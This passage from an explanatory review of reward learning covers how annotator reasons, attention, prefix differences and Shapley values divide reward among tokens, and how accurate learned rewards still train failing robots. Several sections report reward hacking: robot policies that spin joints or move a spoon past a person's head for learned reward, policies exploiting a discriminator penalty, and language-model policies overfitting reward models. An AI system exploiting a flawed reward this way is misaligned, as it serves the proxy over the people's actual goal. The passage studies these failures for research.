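It is hard to tell whether the reason an annotator gives is the real one. Someone who dislikes a clip without knowing why may tick "smoothness" because it is on the list. When a clip wins only because the other was terrible, the annotator still has to find something good about the winner. Nayak and colleagues did not test whether the reasons annotators ticked had influenced their choices. One test would be to change only the robot's distance from obstacles and see whether people who had ticked "safe clearance" changed their preference.

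Questions about separate criteria or events partly avoid this problem. An annotator can judge which robot was faster without explaining an overall choice, and another person can check the answer with a stopwatch. However, these answers don't show how much speed matters compared with care. Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer, more complete and more factual, but less relevant. Overall preferences contain some information about how much each criterion matters, so Laguna's model can learn its weights from them.

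A missing criterion can do more damage than a poorly chosen weight. When Wu and colleagues left out the factuality reward, the share of sentences that their factuality model classified as free of errors fell to 64.0%, below the 73.5% measured before reinforcement learning. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer because the model copied large parts of the source passages. The researchers knew which criterion they had removed, but annotators may not notice that one is missing. If none of them thinks to mention scratches on the table, a reward built only from named criteria includes no penalty for them, whereas an overall preference might still reflect them.

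FPL reduces this risk by letting the list grow. On the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. On the shorts task, annotators first looked at whether the robot made each fold, then at wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved. The paper describes the shorts criteria as freely written in one place and fixed in advance in another, so it is unclear whether annotators thought of the later criteria themselves.

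## Dividing a language model's reward among words and passages

Marking errors and naming criteria both require new labels. Several teams instead take an ordinary reward model, trained on choices between complete responses, and divide its single score among the words or passages of each response. They mainly aim to speed up training, but every such division also attributes the reward to particular parts of the response.

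### One score at the end of a response

When a policy writes a response, it usually gets the reward model's score only at the last token. At every token it also pays a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which discourages strange text that happens to score well. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y)$$

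Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the original model give to the token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score $R(x,y)$ counts only at the last token.

The penalty doesn't show which words earned the score. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has to infer this from many responses. It trains a second network to predict the remaining reward based on the text so far, and makes a token more likely if the reward turns out higher than predicted. Those predictions are hard to learn when the only informative reward comes after hundreds of tokens.

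Suppose an answer consists of a recommendation followed by a reason, and the reward model gives it a reward of 6. Usually, the last token of the reason gets the whole 6.

### Shares of attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's own attention weights. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the attention that the last token pays to each earlier token in the model's final layer, averages it over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales it so that the weights on the response add up to 1. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, the token's share of the score is

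$$\lambda\,\alpha_t\,R(x,y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much of the score moves away from the last token. With $\lambda = 1$ and 30% of the attention on the recommendation, the recommendation gets 1.8 and the reason gets 4.2.

The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the response, so dividing the reward takes almost no extra computation. However, the policy and the reward model need to split text into the same tokens.

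Every token's share has the same sign as the total, as with Hindsight PRIOR's targets. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad passages get equal credit if they attract equal attention. The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output also applies here, and the model combines information in many places before the final layer.

### Differences between partial responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, score the response after every token and give each token the change in the score:

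$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt alone scores 0, the prompt with the recommendation scores 2, and the complete answer scores 6. The recommendation then gets a reward of 2 and the reason gets 4. A token that lowers the score gets a negative reward.

This takes little compute because a reward model of this kind processes text from left to right. Its internal state at each token summarises the text up to that point, so one pass through the response produces all the states, and the small output layer turns each into a score. The reward model needs no further training.

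The shares add up to $R(x,y) - R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is the score for the prompt with no response. In the example $R(x)$ is 0, so the shares add up to the full score $R(x,y)$, but this isn't true in general.

Early and colleagues used the same arithmetic to extract step rewards from their embedding-space LSTM. A standard language reward model has the same weakness because its training doesn't constrain the intermediate scores.

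### Shapley values

The prefix differences depend on the order of the passages. The recommendation gets credit for what it adds to an empty answer, while the reason gets credit for what it adds to an answer that already has a recommendation. Adding the reason to the recommendation raises the score by 4, but if the reason alone would score 1, most of that increase comes from having both passages.

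Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, remove the dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the parts could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Credit to recommendation | Credit to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, then reason | 2 | 4 |
| Reason, then recommendation | 5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The shares still add up to 6. For $N$ parts, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

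$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is how much part $i$ adds to the score when it joins the parts in $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those parts come before it. This is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; a part that never changes the score gets nothing; interchangeable parts get equal shares; and if two scores are added together, each part's shares are added too.

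These conditions define a fair way to split the benefit of having both passages, but other splits may also be sensible. Someone deciding whether to delete the reason wants to know how far the score would fall. It would fall by 4, while the reason's Shapley value is only 2.5.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as rewards. It scores each combination of parts by keeping those parts in place and filling the other positions with blank spaces, and it gives the empty combination a score of 0. Each part's value becomes a reward at that part's last token, and a setting like ABC's $\lambda$ can leave some of the original score at the end.

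Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of parts. The study's summaries were 53 tokens long, which would mean $2^{53}$ combinations, or about nine quadrillion. The study therefore uses Owen values, which arrange the parts in nested groups, such as words within phrases. To find a word's share, the method tries different combinations within that word's group but includes or leaves out each other group as a block. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of parts, so 53 tokens need a few thousand.

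Using larger parts saves more compute. The parts can be phrases, which a parser identifies, or sentences if the response is long. On the summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards rose about equally well. Each version was run only once, because repeating the token version would have taken too much compute.

### SHAP and LIME with a search for the best mixture

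*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. Both mask different combinations of tokens, record the reward model's score for each, and fit a simple formula that gives every token a fixed contribution. They differ in how much weight the fit gives each masked version. SHAP's weighting makes the contributions equal to Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues also use Owen values to save time.

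They then pass the contributions through a softmax and multiply each share by the total score. This discards useful information. In the earlier example, contributions of 3.5 and 2.5 become shares of about 73% and 27%, or rewards of 4.4 and 1.6. The softmax also removes the signs, much as attention does. Suppose a poor answer scores −2 because a helpful passage contributes 1 and a harmful one contributes −3. The helpful passage gets a share of about 98%, so it receives nearly all of the penalty.

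The final reward is a weighted mix of the shares from SHAP, LIME or attention and the original score given at the end of the response. The weights are chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how they affect the outcome and uses it to decide which weights to try next. Each of the 25 trials trained the policy on 80 samples and measured its average reward on validation prompts. A full training run then used the best weights.

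Explaining each response takes up to about $k^2$ passes through the reward model for a sequence of $k$ tokens, not counting the compute used by the trials. The search also favours whichever mixture trains the highest-scoring policy, even if that mixture describes the reward model inaccurately.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Each of these methods except RED keeps the total reward for every complete response the same. As with RUDDER, the best policy therefore remains the best, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Cao and colleagues' proof uses this argument. RED leaves out the prompt's score, which lowers the total for every response to that prompt by the same amount, so the best response is still the best.

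With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 200-token response counts about 13% as much as the same reward at the start. A policy could then get a higher discounted return by writing responses that earn their reward early, even if their total reward were lower. Cao and colleagues avoid this by using a discount factor of 1.

The balance between the score and the penalty also has to stay the same. Chan and colleagues first present a version of ABC that adds the attention shares to the original score, which doubles the total. This halves the relative strength of the penalty, though it would be harmless if the score were the only reward. The version with $\lambda$ avoids the problem.

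Dividing the reward by attention shares or Shapley values also conflicts with how PPO uses rewards. PPO evaluates each choice of words by the rewards from that point on, assuming that earlier rewards are already fixed. But under both methods, the credit for the recommendation depends on the reason that follows it.

Suppose the policy has written the recommendation and could finish with a different reason, which scores 4 alone and 5 with the recommendation. The new reason's Shapley value is the average of 4 and 5 − 2, which is 3.5. The original reason gets only 2.5, although it brings the total to 6, so PPO would favour the reason that makes the worse answer. Cao and colleagues leave 20% of the score at the end on two of their tasks. Doing that here would give 3.8 for the new reason and 3.2 for the original, so PPO would still favour the worse answer. Prefix differences give 3 for the new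 reason and 4 for the original, which is the right order, because the credit for the recommendation stays at 2 whatever comes next.

The proofs about the best policy still hold in this example because they compare total rewards. But they don't guarantee that PPO's updates lead towards that policy. Chan and colleagues describe ABC as potential-based shaping, but their potential depends on the finished response as well as the text so far, so it is a true potential only if the continuation is fixed. Nobody has measured how often this causes problems, though it doesn't prevent large gains in reward, as the results below show.

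Dividing a reward without changing its total does not change the reward model's accuracy, because the model predicts that people will prefer the response with the higher total. If the model overrates long answers, the division spreads that error over more tokens. The division can help the policy earn the reward faster. Chan and colleagues warn that this could worsen overfitting to a flawed reward, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

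### What faster training shows

Chan and colleagues used the same three kinds of task as Cao and colleagues. In the first, the small model GPT-2 completes movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier provides the reward. In the second, a model summarises Reddit posts. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) for this, and Cao and colleagues trained Pythia (1 billion). In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answers users' requests and receives its reward from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

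The table shows average rewards. Chan and colleagues averaged over training, while Cao and colleagues tested the finished policies, so figures are comparable only within a row. "Equal shares" means every token gets the same part of the score.

| Task | Method tested | Score at the end | Equal shares | Method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Attention | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | Attention | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
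| Requests | Attention | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Movie reviews | Shapley | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Shapley | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Requests | Shapley | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

On movie reviews, the policy needed fewer than half as many steps with attention shares to match the best reward it reached with the score at the end. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On requests, equal shares achieved about 86% of the improvement without identifying any important words. When Chan and colleagues forced the model to write longer reviews, failures became common with the score at the end, but equal shares prevented them.

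Shapley values beat equal shares by a wide margin on all three tasks, which is better evidence that it matters where the credit goes. But the ranking of the baselines changed between experiments. On movie reviews, equal shares did worse than giving the whole score at the end in the 2024 experiments and better in the 2025 ones. The reverse happened on requests, even though Cao and colleagues built on the earlier code for both tasks.

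Language models also judged the results, preferring ABC's answers to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. They preferred SCAR's output to that from ordinary training 61% of the time for summaries and 56% for requests, and preferred it to ABC's 60% and 55% of the time. On summaries, a reward nearly three times as high brought a much smaller improvement in judged quality.

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering, summarisation, and a task with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that, on question answering, RED improved both PPO and another training algorithm with all three base models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. ABC did worse than ordinary PPO on this task, which they suggest was because attention failed to capture the true credit. They judged the methods by the reward model's scores and GPT-4's assessments, which measure the trained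 policies rather than the credit given to individual tokens.

Koo and colleagues trained policies on two datasets of requests. The table gives the average reward, followed by how often a language model preferred the policy's answers to those from before reinforcement learning.

| Division of the reward | Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the end | 5.94 / 48.7% | 4.35 / 57.6% |
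| Attention | 6.24 / 51.4% | 4.42 / 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 / 54.0% | 4.46 / 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 / 54.4% | 4.46 / 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, after search | 6.58 / 56.3% | 4.51 / 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, after search | 5.74 / 51.0% | 4.44 / 59.6% |

On the helpfulness data, ordinary training raised the reward from 5.40 to 5.94, but the judge slightly preferred the original model. Koo and colleagues suspect overfitting to the reward model. Policies trained with SHAP or LIME alone earned no more reward than the ordinarily trained policy but did better with the judge. Dividing the reward can therefore change the policy that training produces, even though it can't correct the reward.

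The mixture of SHAP and LIME earned the highest reward on both datasets. Adding attention to the mixture lowered the reward, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. The researchers conclude that 25 trials were too few for the larger search. They didn't include a baseline that divides the reward equally, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from putting credit in the right places.

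The evidence for the attributions themselves is a handful of examples. In one movie review from Cao and colleagues, SCAR gives negative credit around "disturbing to sit through" and its largest positive credit to "moving", while ABC gives a large share to the final full stop. SCAR's version looks much more sensible. But neither Cao and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, nor Koo and colleagues measured across many responses whether the tokens with the most credit mattered most to the reward model. Li and colleagues list as an advantage that redistribution can work without being optimal, so good training results are weak evidence for any particular division.

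### Scoring fragments

Prefix differences and Shapley values both depend on scores for partial text, but the reward model learned only from complete responses. A fragment such as "You should never" might score badly until the next few words turn it into sensible advice. RED would then penalise the opening and reward the words that complete it, though the total would still be correct.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of the researchers behind SCAR, makes this objection to earlier methods that score partial text. It presents SCAR as a solution because SCAR assigns credit within a complete response. But SCAR calculates that credit by scoring versions of the response with blanks in them, which may be even less familiar to the reward model than an unfinished sentence. Cao and colleagues themselves list the assumption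 that the model can score partial text as a limitation. This assumption fails completely for rewards that depend only on a final answer, as in mathematics, because removing the answer leaves nothing to check.

They say a better way to score a combination of parts would be to keep those parts, have the policy write the rest many times, and average the scores. Every scored text would then be complete. But the policy would have to write new text for each of thousands of combinations, so they use blanks instead.

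Replacing words with blanks also affects what the attribution means. Shapley values come from changing the input, so they are closer to a test of faithfulness than attention weights are. However, they measure how the score changes when words are removed, while a developer usually wants to know how it would change if the policy had written something else.

### Reward models trained on sentences

Training the reward model to score parts of a response from the start could reduce this problem and improve its preference predictions. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) does this without labels for individual sentences. It scores sentences rather than tokens because a single token often has no clear meaning on its own, so even people find tokens hard to score.

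A separate model splits each response into sentences, since punctuation alone is unreliable in code and mathematics. The reward model produces a score at the end of each sentence, and the sentence's reward $\hat r_i$ is the change since the previous one, as in RED. The response's score is a weighted sum of these rewards, which goes into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\hat r_i$$

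If all the weights are equal, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving an ordinary reward model that scores the whole response. The new model therefore learns the weights through attention, comparing its internal state after each sentence with its state at the end.

In the earlier example, the prefix scores were 0, 2 and 6, so the rewards for the two sentences are 2 and 4. With equal weights of 1, the total is 6, and raising the middle prefix score from 2 to 3 wouldn't change it. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the total is 3.5, and the same change would lower it to 3. The preference labels therefore influence the intermediate scores, unlike in a standard reward model. They still don't determine the correct reward for each sentence because, as in Preference Transformer, different combinations of weights and rewards can give the same total. Unlike Preference Transformer, though, this model includes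 the weights in the reward that trains the policy.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences for 64,000 prompts. On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses, it did 2.7% better on average than a model that scores whole responses. Policies trained with it and answers it selected from several candidates also beat all the alternatives on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers. Preference accuracy therefore rose, which dividing a finished model's score cannot achieve.

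The gain is small, and RewardBench is no longer a demanding test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that top models score above 95% on it. The paper also reports that GPT-4 chose some of the benchmark's correct answers, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. That bias would probably help both models in this comparison about equally, but it makes the result less informative about human preferences. Models score about 20 points lower on the newer *RewardBench 2*, which leaves more room to detect a difference. A higher score on any test of preference accuracy still wouldn't show that the sentence rewards are right.

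### Reasoning and tool use

Assigning credit gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on assigning credit in language-model training, published between January 2024 and July 2026. A single answer to a hard mathematics problem can run to 30,000 tokens. An agent that browses the web or repairs software may take dozens of turns, and one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and fails, giving every action equal credit also penalises every correct action after that call. Of the survey's 56 core methods, 21 deal only with reasoning and 35 deal at least partly with agents, including four for several agents working together.

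The survey distinguishes predictions of success from claims about causes. To measure what an action contributed, a researcher would return to the exact situation before the action, run the task once with it and once with an alternative, and repeat this enough times to average out chance. The measured contribution depends on the alternative chosen and on how the agent continues. Without such a comparison, the output of a reward model or an AI judge is only a proxy for an action's effect.

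Returning to an earlier point in a single response mostly means giving the model the same text again, although even this can introduce some noise. For an agent, it also means restoring the files, web pages and programs it was using. Blanking out a tool call, as SCAR does with a phrase, would leave the tool's result in the record and produce a history that could never have happened.

A record of the text may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent always succeeds, and something missing from the record determines both which of two tools it uses and which tool would work. The record would look the same whether the tool it used on a given occasion was better or worse on average than the other, so more records of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

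In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) apply Shapley values to this kind of causal comparison. They replace some actions in a recorded trajectory with ones a baseline policy might have taken, then simulate what would have followed. Wherever the new trajectory matches the recorded one, they keep the recorded outcome, so that chance events don't change without a reason. The Shapley formula divides the resulting differences in return among the actions. They prove that rewards based on these values preserve the best policy, and their estimator calculates all the values in time proportional to the length of the trajectory.

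One of their test tasks separates skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward whatever the agent does, so the last action should get no credit even when the reward is 1. Their method gives it none, and gives the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch. None of the established methods they compared did both.

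This tests the attribution directly, which the language-model experiments do not do. The researchers could run the test because they knew the true causes in their three small environments and could simulate the alternatives. In those environments, the method also learned from less experience than its competitors, some of which never learned the task. Applying it to a language-model agent would require a way to rerun tool calls and web sessions from the middle of a task. According to the survey, 19 of the 42 papers it covers in detail are already designed around limits on such reruns.

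## Accurate reward models that train failing robots, and how they can be repaired

When researchers know the true reward, they can check whether an accurate reward model has learned what causes it. Tien and colleagues did this with simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. Their reward models ranked more than 92% of unseen pairs of trajectories correctly. But robots trained on those rewards almost never scratched the itch, rarely reached the target and failed at feeding two times in five.

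### How the wrong cause predicts the right preference

The study describes the problem with a causal diagram. Some features of the robot's situation, such as its distance from the target, determine the true reward. The true reward and some noise in the evaluator's judgement determine the evaluator's preference. Other features, such as the speed of the robot's joints, don't affect the reward but may still vary with it, because they share a cause with the features that matter or because of how the researchers collected the data.

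If a robot arm usually moves faster in trajectories where it reaches the target, a reward model can predict many preferences from speed alone. Held-out comparisons come from the same kind of behaviour, so speed predicts those too and the model's accuracy stays high. But a policy trained on this reward can move fast without reaching the target, which breaks the correlation. A second version of the diagram adds causes that are visible to the evaluator but missing from the reward model's input, such as whether food has fallen off a spoon.

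To get trajectories of varying quality, the team made 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of an expert policy's actions random. A program then labelled pairs of trajectories by comparing their true returns. The largest dataset paired each of 324 trajectories with every other one, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. That is a very large number of labels for this field, but they cover only 324 trajectories, all mixtures of one expert's actions and random ones. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

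The table shows results for the largest dataset. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More data helped with feeding, where success was only 5.7% with 780 comparisons, but hardly helped with scratching. In reaching, the largest dataset gave the most accurate reward model and the highest success rate, but also the worst true return. That return was −42.7, compared with −13.3 for the smallest dataset and −5.6 for a policy trained on the true reward.

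### Ruling out a failure of policy training

A robot can also fail because the reinforcement-learning algorithm didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. To check this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the bad policy trained on it and the good policy trained on the true reward. If the algorithm were at fault, the good policy should have scored higher.

The bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward on all three tasks: 45.0 to 3.4 in reaching, 277 to 124 in feeding, and 16.6 to 10.3 in scratching. The algorithm had worked as intended, and a better one would not have switched to the good policy, because that would have lowered the learned reward.

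A fourth task, with a two-legged running robot, had the opposite result. With the largest dataset, the good policy scored 816 under the learned reward, and the policy trained on that reward scored 191. The reward therefore ranked them correctly, and the algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. Without comparing the two policies' scores under the learned reward, both kinds of failure look the same, since each produces an accurate reward model and a robot that performs poorly.

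### Credit for spinning and for missing the mouth

To find out what the learned rewards favoured, the team computed gradient saliency maps for every time step of a trajectory from the bad policy. They also mapped how widely each input feature varied.

The second map is necessary because a small gradient can add up to a large reward. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of joint speed and falls by 5 for each unit of distance from the target. If speed can increase by 50 units but distance can shrink by only 0.2, the robot can gain 5 by spinning its joints but only 1 by reaching toward the target.

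A similar failure occurred in the reaching task, where the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward had only a slight positive gradient for joint speed, but speed varied enormously once the arm was spinning. Fast movement was slightly more common in high-reward states in the training data. The map also showed credit for moving away from the target along one axis, and for applying force at one of the joints, which the true reward penalises. Yet the reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target in the test data, and went wrong only when the folded arm also spun.

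In the feeding task, the fault involved a feature that did matter. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A sensible reward for this feature is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved roughly like $d$. In front of the face, the two are identical, because $-|d| = d$ when $d$ is negative. At 0.1 behind the mouth, the sensible reward is −0.1 and the learned one is +0.1, so the robot earns more for moving the spoon past the person's head than for feeding them. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the comparisons rarely distinguished the two rewards.

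The scratching robot's reward had the same fault and also gave credit for commands to two of the arm's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

These maps located the faults, but reading them took some knowledge of the task. The gradient for the spoon's position was almost constant, which looks wrong only to someone who knows that it should change sign at the mouth. The researchers also made the maps after the robots had failed, using the behaviour that exposed the problem. On a training trajectory, a slight gradient for joint speed might have seemed harmless. The fault in the tree that rewarded a car for facing away from its goal was easier to spot because it was written out as a rule.

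### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

To find out what makes misidentification worse, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds. The robot then did much better at the reaching task, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these distractors left in. Removing them did not help with the feeding task, because the spoon's position does affect the true reward and had to stay.

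This remedy requires someone to know which features are irrelevant. One alternative is to ask evaluators for the reasons behind their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains the reward model to base its preferences on those reasons instead of on incidental differences between the trajectories, and reports significantly less causal confusion than existing methods.

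Two kinds of label noise led to far worse policies than perfect labels did, even though test accuracy was at least as high. In one, the program chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the higher return, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In the other, it skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy trained worse policies than models with 98.5%.

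Skalse and colleagues showed that the frequency of mistakes can be informative, but estimating it requires many judgements of the same pair or of similar ones. Here each pair had one label, and a network with thousands of parameters could fit some of the mistakes as if they were part of the reward.

Hiding a cause of the true reward from the reward model did even more harm. In the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's inputs included everything that affected the true reward, but only 4.0% of the time when they left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed this information but the policy didn't. The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, where the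 reward model also had full information, so other details of the set-up clearly mattered a great deal.

A reward model may fail even when its inputs contain all the necessary measurements, as happened in the scratching task. The robot earned the reward only if it touched the itch, moved far enough from its previous point of contact and didn't press too hard. More data, a larger network and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a successful scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network relied on a few features that were weakly informative throughout the trajectory because these were easier to learn than a combination that mattered only at certain moments.

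### Right on the training data, wrong where the policy goes

A direct comparison of the learned and true step rewards has to ignore differences in scale and shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which does this.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward function $R$ into a standard form:

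$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average is over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$ chosen independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for arriving at $s'$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

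$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards match perfectly apart from scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward, first on the reward model's training data and then on the behaviour that occurred during policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-training data | Distance during policy training |
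|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All causes visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some causes hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network's predictions had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true reward on the training data, but zero on the behaviour that the policy went on to produce. The smaller network did slightly worse on the training data but better during policy training, so a researcher who compared the two only on the training data would have chosen the worse reward model.

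Noisy labels produced the same pattern, but those distances correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97, so the differences are too small to explain much. By contrast, the step rewards of the model with hidden causes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the true ones even on the training data, so the measure revealed the fault before any policy had trained on that model.

A theorem in the 2020 paper explains why the choice of data matters. Suppose a policy is optimal for the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$. With finitely many states and actions, the true return it loses is at most

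$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ has to be large enough to cover the steps that the optimal policies take more often than the coverage distribution does. If the best policy for $\hat R$ takes a step 100 times as often, $K$ is at least 100. If the coverage distribution never includes that step, no value of $K$ is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing. The spinning arm is a case of this kind, since hardly any of the training trajectories contained such fast spinning.

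Even with good coverage, the guarantee is limited. A distance is "sound" if a small value always keeps the loss small relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound.

EPIC also requires the true reward. When it is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data, reasoning that a larger group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This would not help if every dataset showed the spoon approaching from the front, because all the models could learn the same signed distance.

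They also point out that a successful policy doesn't prove that the reward is right. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it chooses C, the worst outcome.

### Two fixes that did not work

A reward model can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy away from them. They trained a second network to distinguish the reward model's training data from the policy's behaviour, and penalised the policy for behaviour that looked unfamiliar. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the results got worse, because the policy found behaviour that exploited errors in the second network as well as the reward model.

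Another response is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. Tien's team tried this for 50 rounds. In each round they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, and trained the reward model and policy further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The team describes this experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that new labels alone may not be enough. It may also matter which trajectories are compared and how the model uses them.

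### Ranking the most confusing examples

In some applications, new behaviour is too dangerous or expensive to collect, so the researcher can only choose which recordings to ask about. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed six small grid tasks to test this situation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Most recordings show agents going straight to the goal and stopping there, so still water is a good sign of success. A reward model that relies on still water will train an agent to stand still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in the same place during training, or the key that the agent must collect is usually yellow, but these patterns disappear in testing.

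Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC) keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks a new recording whose place in the list should be most informative for the reward model, then asks the evaluator enough questions to find that place. If the list contains 20 recordings with different returns, placing a new one takes at most five questions, and its place shows how it compares with all 20. The reward model then trains on all of these comparisons.

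IMPEC had a higher average return than standard training on all six tasks with the same number of questions. On a task with lava to avoid, the average was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with standard training. The gains were tiny on two tasks, and each average comes from only five runs. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, two runs failed with IMPEC and six with standard training, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Asking about the most informative pairs without ranking them also led to six failures, so choosing informative questions did not reduce failures by itself.

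Standard training matched IMPEC's consistency when it had 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues call this ten times as much data, but they count only the 150 comparisons that IMPEC started with. IMPEC asked another 150 questions to rank recordings, so in total it used about a fifth as many questions as standard training.

A ranked list also spreads mistakes, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong half of the list and imply wrong comparisons with many others. The experiments used little label noise, which the researchers name as a limitation. IMPEC also depends on the recordings containing a counterexample, such as an agent standing still away from the goal. Without one, asking more questions cannot teach the reward model to distinguish stillness from success.

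### Correcting a reward where the policy exploits it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the faulty reward itself to produce the counterexamples. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a reward function that a person has written by hand, $\hat r_0$, and learns a correction $g$ from preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_0(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the trained policy exploits the reward, its trajectories should score well on the reward but lose these comparisons. PBRR then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far and starts the next round.

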